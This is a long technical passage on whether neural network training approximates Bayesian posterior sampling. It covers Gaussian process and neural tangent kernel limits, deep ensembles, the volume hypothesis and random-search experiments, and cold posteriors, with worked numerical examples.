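Take a network with one hidden layer of n units. Write hⱼ(x) for unit j's weighted sum of the input numbers and φ for the nonlinear function. The output is

f(x) = Σ vⱼ φ(hⱼ(x))

where vⱼ is the weight on unit j. Suppose that all the weights are independent random draws from bell curves centred on zero, and that each vⱼ has variance a/n. Then f is a random function before any training. At a single input, f(x) is a sum of n independent terms with the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian as n grows. The theorem also covers the values of f at several inputs together, which become jointly Gaussian. In the limit, f is therefore a draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel

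K(x, x′) = a E[φ(h(x)) φ(h(x′))]

Dividing the variance by n stops the output from growing with the number of units.

Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, used this limit to understand Bayesian neural networks. He pointed out that a prior on a network's weights has no direct meaning and matters through the prior over functions that it implies. With suitably scaled weights, the prior over functions converges as the network grows, so he saw no need to keep a network small to avoid overfitting. Williams (1996), in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, called Neal's result an existence proof because it does not give the kernel. He derived the kernel for two kinds of hidden unit and noted that infinite networks may be easier to compute with than finite ones.

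For deeper networks, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, so that each layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs. The kernel for each layer then follows from the one before:

K₁(x, x′) = a (x·x′)/d + b

Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = a E[φ(u) φ(v)] + b

The input consists of d numbers, and b is the variance of the biases, the random constants added to the weighted sums. The variables u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances Kₗ(x, x) and Kₗ(x′, x′), and covariance Kₗ(x, x′).

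The layers of a real network have finite width, so the inputs to later layers are only roughly Gaussian, and the errors might build up. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that the limit still holds when all the layers widen together, even at different rates. Their proof requires φ to be continuous and to grow at most linearly, |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u|, which is true of nearly all the functions in common use. Without such a bound the result can fail, for example when φ turns a Gaussian input into a Cauchy variable, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

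A small example makes the kernel concrete. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values alone. With one hidden layer of ReLUs, two input numbers, a = 2, no biases and inputs of length 1, the kernel depends only on the angle α between the inputs:

K(α) = (sin α + (π − α) cos α) / π

It equals 1 when the two inputs are the same, 0.61 when they are 60° apart, 0.32 at 90° and 0 when they point in opposite directions.

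### Bayesian inference in the limit

Suppose someone observes outputs y, without noise, at the training inputs X. For a Gaussian process with kernel K, the posterior at a new input x is a bell curve with

mean = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

variance = K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x)

where K(X, X) is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and K(x, X) is the row of values between the new input and each of them. In the ReLU example, take one training input x₁ with output 1. At an input 60° away, the posterior mean is 0.61 and the variance is 1 − 0.61² = 0.63.

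These predictions are an average over all infinitely wide networks, weighted by the posterior. The prior doesn't depend on the number of examples, so this is a predictive match. But it applies to networks trained by Bayesian inference, and few people train networks that way.

Finite Bayesian networks can come close to the Gaussian process limit. Matthews and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with networks that had three hidden layers of 50 units, using a slow but reliable method to sample from the networks' posteriors. Their predictions agreed closely on five of six small datasets. On the sixth, which concerned the resistance of yacht hulls, the finite network predicted better. For one dataset with 100 examples, sampling took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took a few seconds. Matthews and colleagues also found that deeper networks approach the limit more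 slowly as they widen.

### Gradient descent and the neural tangent kernel

When gradient descent takes a small step to reduce the error on a training example at x′, the output at another input x changes too. The size of the change is proportional to the error and to

Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ) (∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the weights θᵢ. Two inputs have a large Θ when the same weights affect both outputs in the same direction. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced this function in 2018 and named it the neural tangent kernel. In a finite network, it depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. They showed that as the layers widen, it approaches a fixed function that stays the same throughout training.

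Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, describe what happens to the weights. A very wide network has so many of them that each needs to move only a vanishingly small distance, though together they change the output enough to fit the data. Because the weights stay so close to their starting values θ₀, the straight-line approximation

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

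becomes exact in the limit. For squared loss and small enough steps, they prove that the gap between the network and this approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the width.

The result of training then has a simple formula. If f₀ is the random function that the network computes at the start, and training continues until it fits the data exactly, the final function is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

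Training corrects the errors of f₀ on the training examples, and Θ determines how far each correction carries over to other inputs. Over many random starts, f₀ averages zero, so the average trained network predicts

Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y

This is the posterior mean of a noise-free Gaussian process with kernel Θ. The loss has no penalty term, which was the source of the prior in ridge regression. The inductive bias comes instead from the starting weights and the path gradient descent takes from them. If training stops early, the average prediction is generally not the posterior mean under Θ for any level of noise.

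The kernels Θ and K are related but different. The weights of the last layer contribute exactly K to Θ, and the earlier layers contribute the rest. Layer by layer,

Θₗ₊₁(x, x′) = Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) + a Θₗ(x, x′) E[φ′(u) φ′(v)]

starting from Θ₁ = K₁, where φ′ is the slope of φ. In the ReLU example this gives

Θ(α) = K(α) + (π − α) cos α / π

which is 2 for identical inputs, 0.94 at 60° and 0.32 at 90°. After training on the single example with output 1, the average network predicts 0.94/2 = 0.47 at 60°, whereas Bayesian inference predicted 0.61. Both methods begin with the same distribution over untrained networks, so the difference comes entirely from how they learn from the example.

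### The spread of trained networks is not a posterior variance

Practitioners often train a deep ensemble, which is a group of networks with different random starts. They average the networks' predictions and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The ensemble's average matches a posterior mean in the infinite-width limit, so one might hope that its spread matches the posterior variance.

With one training example, the final function is

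f(x) = f₀(x) + c(x) (y − f₀(x₁)), where c(x) = Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁)

The only random part is f₀, whose kernel is K. The variance of f(x) is therefore

K(x, x) − 2c(x) K(x, x₁) + c(x)² K(x₁, x₁)

At 60° this is 1 − 2 × 0.47 × 0.61 + 0.47² = 0.65. The posterior variance under Θ is 2 − 0.94²/2 = 1.56, more than twice as large.

| After one example with output 1 | 60° away | 90° away |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks: mean | 0.47 | 0.16 |
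| Trained networks: variance | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Posterior under Θ: mean | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Posterior under Θ: variance | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| Posterior under K: mean | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Posterior under K: variance | 0.63 | 0.90 |

Before training, the networks' outputs have a variance given by the kernel K, but training corrects those outputs using a different kernel, Θ. A Gaussian process posterior requires the same kernel for the initial variance and the correction.

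Lee and colleagues conclude that the trained networks are not posterior samples from any probabilistic model, except possibly when K and Θ are multiples of each other. That happens, for example, when φ leaves its input unchanged and the network has no biases. For Gaussian process priors, one noise-free example is enough to see why. After observing it, a process with kernel k predicts k(x, x₁)/k(x₁, x₁) times the observed output. This equals the trained networks' average for every x and x₁ only if k is a constant multiple of Θ. That constant would multiply the posterior variance by the same factor everywhere, but the variances in the table differ by a factor of 2.4 at 60° and 2.1 at 90°.

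Someone who already knows the training inputs can still construct a prior that matches. In the example, draw an untrained network f₀ and an independent Gaussian number z, and let

g(x) = f₀(x) + c(x) (z − f₀(x₁))

Then g(x₁) = z, so observing the output y at x₁ reveals that z = y and nothing about f₀. The posterior for g is therefore exactly the distribution of the trained networks. However, this prior changes with the training input x₁, much as Sollich's prior for the SVM changed with the number of examples.

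The randomness matters even when only one network is trained. At 60° the average prediction is 0.47, but a single network typically differs from it by about 0.8, the square root of 0.65. If the starting function were zero at every input, each network would return the posterior mean, and the ensemble would have no spread. The average prediction therefore depends on Θ, and the spread depends on the distribution of starting functions.

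To check the formulas, Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the outputs followed the predictions throughout training. The final distribution resembled the Bayesian posterior under K but differed noticeably from it.

### Turning trained networks into posterior samples

Freezing every layer except the last makes the two kernels agree. The frozen layers then contribute nothing to the tangent kernel, which becomes K, the kernel of the starting functions. Lee and colleagues show that each trained network is then a sample from the posterior under K. In the example, c(x) at 60° changes from 0.47 to 0.61, and the variance becomes 1 − 2 × 0.61 × 0.61 + 0.61² = 0.63, which matches Bayes' rule. The drawback is that the hidden layers keep their random starting weights.

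He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, train all the layers and change the starting function instead. They add to each network a random function δ(x) that training cannot alter. To build it, they draw a second set of random weights θ*, set those in the last layer to zero, and compute

δ(x) = ∇f(x, θ₀)·θ*

In the infinite-width limit, δ is independent of f₀ and has the kernel Θ − K, so f₀ + δ has the kernel Θ. The starting functions now have the same kernel that training uses to correct them, so each trained network is a sample from the posterior under Θ. In the example, the variance at 60° rises from 0.65 to 1.56, while the average prediction stays at 0.47. To allow for noise in the outputs, the method adds random noise to each network's training outputs and penalises movement away from the starting weights.

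They prove that, with noise-free data, the posterior variance under Θ is at least as large as the variance of an ordinary ensemble, which is at least as large as the posterior variance under K. The modified ensemble is therefore at least as cautious as the other two. Whether the extra caution helps depends on the problem, and He and colleagues say no general answer is possible because models are always misspecified in practice.

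Their experiments gave mixed results. They trained networks on the first 700,000 records in a set of flight delays from 2008, then tested them on later flights. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones on flights soon after the training period, but better on flights later in the year. In another test, they trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on both digits and letters, counting every answer on a letter as an error. Among answers given with at least 60% confidence, the modified ensembles had an error rate over 15% lower than the alternatives, but they made about 0.2% more errors on digits alone. When the networks were trained on photographs of objects and shown house numbers as the unfamiliar images, there was no clear difference in how well confidence predicted errors.

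The modified ensemble samples from a true posterior, but the user still has to decide whether its prior is sensible for the problem. In the classification tests, He and colleagues had to match the scale of Θ to the scale of the training outputs, and found that changing this setting could improve performance on familiar inputs while worsening it on unfamiliar ones, or the reverse.

### Features do not change during training

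The architecture, the nonlinearity and the variances of the starting weights fix K and Θ before training begins, so the training examples can't change which inputs count as similar. In a fully connected network, both kernels depend on the inputs only through their lengths and the angles between them. If the correct output depends on just one of 100 input numbers, all 100 still count equally in the kernels, however much data there is. A finite network can learn features that suit the problem by increasing the weights on the useful number.

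For the same reason, the posterior variance does not depend on the training outputs, since its formula contains X but not y. Surprising outputs therefore do not make a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel less certain. In a finite network with several outputs, the outputs share hidden units, so data on one output could reveal which features are useful for another. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs become independent under the prior, so data on one carry no information about the others.

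Researchers call this regime lazy training. Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach argued that it may be too simple to describe realistic networks. Lee and colleagues replied with experiments, including one on a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image. The network had 1,024 channels in each layer, and its straight-line approximation behaved much like the network itself when they trained both on 50,000 small images. But they found that the approximation got worse as the dataset grew, unless the network became wider too. With the log loss commonly used for classification, the outputs can keep growing late in training, and a network that has already drifted from its approximation may then drift much further.

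Good agreement in some wide networks doesn't show that other networks work the same way. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some layers of modern networks may be far from this regime. They also cite experiments in which infinitely wide networks matched or outperformed finite ones for many fully connected architectures, but did worse for convolutional networks without pooling (a step that merges neighbouring positions). These theorems do not settle whether an ordinary finite network trained by SGD resembles a posterior sample.

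### Other limits and other priors

The Gaussian limit depends on the prior for the weights, and recent work has changed that prior to recover some of what is lost in the limit. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi, 2025) studies networks in which all the weights leaving a hidden unit share one random variance. With ordinary Gaussian weights, each unit's contribution to the output vanishes as the layer widens, and the kernel converges to a fixed function. If the shared variances have heavy tails, a few units can still contribute substantially however wide the layer is. The kernel then remains random, and the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels.

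Apollonio and colleagues work out the posterior for this mixture when the outputs have Gaussian noise. The posterior can now give more weight to kernels that explain the outputs well, so the data can affect which inputs count as similar. The network's different outputs also remain dependent on each other. Apollonio and colleagues mention a related recent result in which random variances for the last layer and the noise lead to a Student-t process, which resembles a Gaussian process but has heavier tails. These results are all about Bayesian inference, so they don't show that gradient descent would give the same predictions.

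*Large Deviation Principles for Convolutional Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli, 2026) proves that a broad class of convolutional networks with Gaussian weights converges to a Gaussian process as the number of channels grows. It also describes how quickly large departures from the limiting kernel become improbable, both under the prior and after conditioning on a fixed set of examples.

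It is also possible to begin with a prior over functions and look for a prior on the weights that produces it. Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, do this for any Gaussian process whose kernel meets some mild conditions. They give the weights θ a density proportional to

exp(−½ ⟨f, S⁻¹f⟩)

where f is the function that the network computes with those weights and S is an operator built from the chosen kernel. The quantity in angle brackets is large for functions that the Gaussian process makes improbable, such as jagged functions when the kernel is smooth. An earlier method, the ridgelet prior, has a cost that grows with the cube of the layer width, while theirs grows in proportion to the number of weights.

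The match is approximate because the formula assigns a density to weights rather than functions, which gives extra probability to functions that many settings of the weights can produce. Alberts and Bilionis tested the method by building networks to imitate Brownian motion, a standard random path, and found numerical evidence that wider networks imitate it better. They also applied the method to data with a periodic pattern, where a user can choose a kernel that expresses her knowledge that the pattern repeats. She could then have a prior that matches her beliefs, which ordinary networks lack, but she would have to replace ordinary training with a method that samples from the posterior.

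## Whether training a finite network samples from a posterior

Researchers have run experiments to test whether SGD reaches each function about as often as sampling from the Bayesian posterior would, because the infinite-width theorems don't establish what happens in ordinary networks.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, give the hypothesis an exact form. Draw a network's weights at random, from a distribution like the one that starts training, and let P(f) be the probability that the network computes the function f. Now take a training set S, and give a function a likelihood of one if it fits S without error and zero otherwise. For every f that fits, Bayes' rule gives

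P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Let P_SGD(f | S) be the probability that SGD, from a random start, ends at f. The hypothesis is that

P_SGD(f | S) ≈ P_B(f | S)

If this holds, one trained network is roughly one random draw from the posterior, and the average of many trained networks approximates the posterior predictive distribution. Because the prior P(f) doesn't depend on the training set, the average's predictions would approximately match those of a Bayesian model with a fixed prior. An SVM's predictions don't have this match.

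### From weights to functions

A single unit with two inputs shows how an even distribution over weights becomes an uneven one over functions. The unit outputs 1 if ax + by + c is positive and 0 otherwise, and x and y can each be 0 or 1. There are four possible inputs and so 16 possible functions. Draw a, b and c uniformly between −1 and 1. A commenter under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a forum post explaining this research, worked out the probabilities of "always 1", OR and AND. The same calculation gives the rest:

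| Function | Probability of each |
|---|---|
| Always 1, always 0 | 13/48 |
| OR, NOR and eight others | 2/48 |
| AND, NAND | 1/48 |
| XOR and its opposite | 0 |

The two constant functions take up more than half of the weight space. The exact distribution of the weights matters less than one might expect. When the weights are drawn from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one, the probability of "always 1" rises from 0.271 to 0.277, and that of AND falls from 0.021 to 0.015.

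Mingard and colleagues estimate that in large networks, the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the same training set can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and that the probable functions tend to be simple and accurate.

That explains the prior, but not why the results of SGD should follow it. Suppose the unit has one training example, which requires an output of 1 when both inputs are 0. Bayesian inference discards every setting in which c is not positive, and "always 1" then has probability 13/24, or about 0.54. Gradient descent can change only c, because a and b are multiplied by zero. Half of the random starts already have a positive c and need no training. In the other half, small steps raise c until it is just above zero, and training stops. The unit then computes "always 1" only if a and b are both positive, which has probability 1/4. Overall, gradient descent ends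 at "always 1" with probability 0.40 instead of 0.54. It ends at NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0, with probability 0.17 instead of 0.08.

"Always 1" is the most likely result of both training and sampling from the posterior, but its probability differs between the two, because training often stops at the edge of the region of weights that fit the data, while the posterior covers the whole region. Mingard and colleagues argue that such differences matter little when the functions' volumes differ enough. A function's basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. If one function's volume is a billion times another's, its basin is probably much larger too, and a factor of two makes little difference. They present this as a heuristic argument, not a proof, and say they would not expect it to hold for an arbitrary learner.

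### Simplicity and Solomonoff's prior

The volume argument resembles an older idea. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that weights every computer program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A hypothesis with a short program gets a high probability, and the length of its shortest program is called its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f). Mingard and colleagues draw on a related result by Leonid Levin, which they apply to the map from weights to functions:

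P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant)

A complicated function therefore can't have a large volume. But the inequality gives only an upper limit on volume, and it also holds when every function is equally probable, so it doesn't prove that a network favours simple functions. Mingard and colleagues cite work by Greg Yang and Hadi Salman showing that the bias towards simple functions starts to disappear in deep networks with certain S-shaped units when the starting weights are large enough.

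Nobody can compute K(f), so the experiments use substitutes. One is the fraction of test inputs that have a nearby input with a different label. A commenter under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* objected that this measures only some kinds of simplicity and that calling it Kolmogorov complexity was misleading. Mingard fully agreed that Kolmogorov complexity was not the best measure here, and said he had used the term because of Levin's bound.

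The objection matters because a network's prior can be very different from Solomonoff's. XOR has a short program, yet the single unit gives it zero probability. A larger network can compute XOR, but any network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation, while a short program may run for a long time.

SGD adds a further difference, because it has to reach a function by small steps. One example where this matters is the rule "output 1 if an odd number of these inputs are 1", for some hidden subset of the inputs. A learner that could check every subset would need only slightly more random examples than there are inputs. But the rules for any two different subsets are uncorrelated over random inputs, so when the subset is large, the gradient contains almost no information about which subset is right. SGD can then fail to find the rule, even though the rule has a very short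 description.

### The experiments of Mingard and colleagues

To test the hypothesis, Mingard and colleagues needed functions they could count, so they reduced each task to two labels and defined a function by the labels it gave to a small test set, usually 100 inputs. With 100 inputs, 2¹⁰⁰ functions (about 10³⁰) still fit the training set.

Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs. They trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even from odd. They also tested convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews, and a smaller network on radar measurements of the ionosphere. To estimate P_SGD, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starts and counted how often each function appeared. They normally stopped training each network as soon as it made no training errors.

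They estimated P_B using the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide version of the network, because randomly drawn weights would almost never have fitted 10,000 images. For squared loss, they drew a million samples from the Gaussian process posterior and turned the outputs into labels. For log loss, they needed a further approximation, which made the probabilities less accurate.

On the digits with squared loss, the two distributions were close. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under each, and their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

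The other networks and datasets also showed correlations, though the points followed the line of equality less closely with the log loss. On the digits, the agreement improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Adding max-pooling, which keeps the largest value from each small patch of an image, raised the probability of the most accurate function on the clothing task under both methods. This would be expected if architecture influences the outcome of training through the prior.

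The agreement on hundreds of functions may reflect agreement about only a handful of hard images. Mingard and colleagues found that each test image had its own probability of being misclassified, and that errors on different images were nearly independent. If only five images out of 100 are doubtful, they produce 32 functions, and two methods that misclassify each of those five images at similar rates will give all 32 functions similar probabilities.

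### Where training and the posterior part

The two distributions diverged when the labels were noisy. Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels for the digits and tested on 50 digits. The average error was 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for the trained networks. Functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian process draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs. Training therefore found nearly all the functions that were probable under the posterior, and many that were not. They attribute this to the volumes of the functions that fit the data, which differ less when those functions are complicated.

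The training settings matter too. With the log loss and Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the average error on the digits depended on the number of examples in each batch:

| Batch size | Average test error |
|---|---|
| 32 | 1.13% |
| 128 | 2.20% |
| 512 | 2.67% |
| 512, with steps four times as large | 2.14% |

With squared loss the trend reversed, and larger batches did better. The architecture and the starting distribution were the same in every row, so the prior P(f) can't explain these differences. Mingard and colleagues describe them as second-order effects, which is fair on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but an engineer would care about an error rate that more than doubles. Mingard and colleagues claim only that the prior explains why networks generalise at all, and they treat how to make them generalise better as a separate question.

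Another doubt is whether the Gaussian process is a good stand-in for the finite network's posterior. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to keep the approximation close, and they cite evidence that it describes the priors of finite networks accurately, but they did not sample from the finite network's posterior. In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a forum debate, one participant objected that the Gaussian process predicts less well than the network, so its posterior can't explain why the network does well. On the digits with squared loss, the Gaussian process predicted slightly better than the network, but on the ionosphere data it did worse, with an error of 5.4% against the network's 4.6%.

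The experiments are also small. Doubling the test set roughly squares the number of training runs needed, so nobody could repeat them directly on a modern language model.

### Finding networks by random search

Random search samples exactly from P_B without using a Gaussian process. It repeatedly draws random weights for a finite network and keeps only the networks that fit the training data. Researchers call this procedure Guess and Check. The volume hypothesis is that it should generalise about as well as SGD.

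Sampling random networks until one fits the training data takes too much computation unless the training set is small. If each example has two possible labels, random guessing gets all n right with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about one in four billion for 32 examples. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used this method with up to 32 training examples and found that the sampled networks made more errors on new examples than networks that SGD had trained to zero error. An earlier study by Chiang and colleagues had found no such gap. Peleg and Hein attribute that result to the study's choice of starting weights and its normalisation of the loss.

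*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that a study by Yang and colleagues from the same year reached the opposite conclusion with larger training sets. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the weight space corresponds to each level of accuracy. Among networks with low training loss, the most common accuracy on new data often matched or exceeded that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, however, this advantage disappeared in sufficiently wide networks.

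Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. They studied networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, so that a network with N weights has exactly 2ᴺ settings. Their goal was to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which starts with a guess for g and wanders through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It accepts a move with probability

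min(1, g(old accuracies) / g(new accuracies))

and after each step multiplies g at its current position by a factor greater than one. Accuracies that it has visited often therefore become harder to enter. Once it visits all of them about equally often, g is roughly right up to a constant, and the algorithm continues with a smaller factor.

They ran it on three small convolutional networks, with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, and two ten-class image datasets. The training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images. The density fell so steeply on either side of its peak that a random network fitting the training data would almost certainly have close to the most common test accuracy. SGD's test accuracy was higher than this, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew.

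This fits Mingard and colleagues' finding that agreement improves with more data, and it makes the earlier results easier to reconcile. With few examples, many functions fit the data, and the path SGD takes makes a large difference. But 600 images is still a small training set, and few people use networks with two-valued weights. The trend may not continue to the sizes used in practice.

A theorem also shows that the volume hypothesis can't be true of every architecture. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study matrix factorisation, in which the learner builds a matrix by multiplying matrices of weights. They prove that Guess and Check generalises worse as the width increases, and describe this as the first case in which it is provably inferior to gradient descent. In a simple version, the learner sees some entries of a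 matrix and must predict the others. Each entry of a product of two random matrices is a sum over the hidden units. As the number of units grows, the entries become independent, so those the learner has seen carry no information about the rest. Gradient descent from small starting weights can do better, because it tends to find matrices with a simple structure.

### The probability of a trained network

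Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network instead of searching for one. They move its weights in a random direction until its predictions have changed by a set amount, measure the distance, and repeat this for many directions. They use these distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding region, weighted by the distribution of the starting weights. This weighted volume is the probability that weights drawn at random from that distribution would lie in the same region and behave almost like the trained network.

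For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is about 1.2 billion bits of information, or about 39 bits for each of the model's 31 million weights. Any particular behaviour of a large network is improbable, so the low probability alone is not evidence against the volume hypothesis. It has to be compared with the probabilities of the alternatives.

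Scherlis and Belrose made one such comparison with image classifiers. They trained one network normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it during training for poor performance on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network generalised worse. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training but smaller by the end, as the hypothesis predicts. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes, because a few unusually long directions can contribute most of the volume and random sampling tends to miss them.

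They call the strong form of the hypothesis, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, "likely false" for real networks. One reason is that gradient descent shrinks the variance of the weights much faster in steep directions than in shallow ones. For example, if two weights start with variance 1 and have losses of ½θ² and 2θ², their posterior variances are 0.5 and 0.2. After one unit of training time without noise, gradient descent leaves variances of about 0.14 and 0.0003.

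Random noise in the gradients could in principle repair this. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that SGD would behave like a known method of posterior sampling, called Langevin dynamics, if the noise were equally strong in every direction and everywhere in weight space. Near a low point with loss ½hθ², noise of variance s² and a small constant step size η, a weight settles into a distribution with variance

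ηs² / (2h)

With a flat prior, the posterior variance is 1/h. SGD has the same variance if ηs² = 2 in every direction, but in practice the noise is stronger in directions where the loss is steeper. If s² is proportional to h, then h cancels and SGD's variance is the same in every direction, whereas the posterior is narrower in steeper directions.

Users can correct some of this by choosing the settings of constant-step SGD so that its long-run distribution approximates a posterior, as Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) show in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. This requires training to continue after the loss has reached a low point. Mingard and colleagues usually stopped at the first epoch without training errors, so any agreement with a posterior they found must have another cause.

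Scherlis and Belrose endorse a weaker hypothesis, that SGD may distribute networks wrongly within each low-loss region but still reaches each region roughly in proportion to its volume. This would be enough for most purposes if all the networks in a region behaved alike. They describe their results as broadly consistent with the hypothesis, but say that more research is needed to confirm or refute any specific version.

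### Is a uniform distribution over weights a prior?

In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, one participant argued that SGD favours solutions with a large volume in weight space, and that anyone who accepts this is using Bayes' rule without naming it. Another replied that an inductive bias is not necessarily a prior distribution, and asked, "What's the prior?" The answer was that the prior is uniform over the weights, but how to describe it as a distribution over functions is an open problem.

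Fixing an architecture and a proper distribution over its weights gives every function f a definite prior probability P(f), even if nobody can calculate it. A uniform distribution over all real numbers is not proper, because its total is infinite. This is a serious problem for ReLU networks. Multiplying the weights going into a hidden unit by any positive number and dividing those coming out by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so a function can occupy an infinite volume of weight space. Scherlis and Belrose encountered infinite volumes in their experiments and used the bell-curve distribution of the starting weights instead. Pakman and colleagues avoided the problem because they used a uniform distribution over finitely many settings, which is proper.

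The reply was nearly right, and replacing "uniform" with "the distribution of the starting weights" would fix it. But that distribution is only the prior. To sample from the posterior, training must also reweight the prior as Bayes' rule requires, and the noisy digits show that it sometimes doesn't.

### Sampling from the posterior on the weights

Researchers can sample from the posterior directly and measure how well it predicts, instead of asking whether SGD resembles it. Mingard and colleagues note that studies using Gaussian processes found similar accuracy for Bayesian and ordinary networks, but that a 2020 study using Monte Carlo sampling on finite networks found larger differences.

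That study was *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, by Wenzel, Roth and colleagues. They sampled weights θ from

exp(−U(θ)/T)

where U is the training loss summed over the examples plus the negative log prior. A temperature T of 1 gives the true posterior, and as T approaches zero only the MAP estimate remains. On a set of small photographs and a set of film reviews, predictions averaged over the true posterior were worse than those of an ordinary SGD-trained network. Predictions improved at temperatures well below 1, which give what the researchers called cold posteriors.

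A coin example shows why this is odd. After seven heads in ten tosses, a flat prior gives a posterior predictive probability of heads of 8/12, or 0.67. At T = 0.1 the probability is 71/102, or 0.70, as if there had been 70 heads in 100 tosses. A cold posterior counts the same data several times. If the prior and likelihood are right and the sampling is accurate, this makes predictions worse on average. The finding therefore suggests that at least one of these conditions failed.

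Wenzel, Roth and colleagues suspected that the prior was at fault. When they drew a network's weights from the standard bell curve, the network tended to give nearly all images the same class, which is an unrealistic assumption about photographs. Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2020 that the problem was the likelihood, because people who build image datasets discard unclear pictures. Suppose a picture enters the dataset only if three people independently give it the same label, and each gives that label with probability p. The probability that all three give that label is p³, so its logarithm is three times that of p, as it would be at a temperature of one third with the prior left unchanged. Aitchison's explanation resembles Sollich's model of the SVM, which also discards some cases before the learner sees them.

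In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues sampled network weights using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes long moves through weight space and accepts or rejects each one so that the samples follow the posterior. Each step requires the gradient over the whole dataset, and they ran the method on hundreds of specialised processors. On test data like the training data, the average over these samples predicted better than either an SGD-trained network or a deep ensemble. The advantage of cold posteriors largely disappeared when they turned off data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image to the training data. Augmentation makes it unclear how many observations each image counts as, and therefore what the likelihood should be.

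The cold posterior effect is therefore weak evidence that Bayesian inference is unsuited to networks. It shows that a likelihood or prior chosen for convenience may not describe the data. The good results of Izmailov and colleagues don't show that SGD samples from the posterior, since they found that SGD's predictions differ from the posterior's.

More recent work has made long sampling runs practical for more networks. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, drew as many as ten million samples for one comparison. They found that when a network has more units than it needs, its posterior is less fragmented, which helps to explain why sampling has recently worked better than people expected. They also found that the posterior for each individual weight comes to resemble the prior. In their simplest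 example, the network computes

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + … + u_M v_M) x

so that only the sum β of the products matters. If the data fix β at 1 and there are 100 units, the covariance between u₁ and v₁ is just 0.01, and each weight on its own varies almost as freely as before training. What the network has learned lies in the combination, so comparing the weights of SGD-trained networks with those of posterior samples one at a time would reveal little.

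### Weight decay, dropout and ensembles

Sampling from the full posterior takes a lot of computation, so people have looked for Bayesian inference in methods that practitioners already use. The oldest claim is about weight decay, which, like the ridge penalty, corresponds to a MAP estimate under a bell-curve prior. In a network, predictions from the MAP estimate can be far from those of the full posterior.

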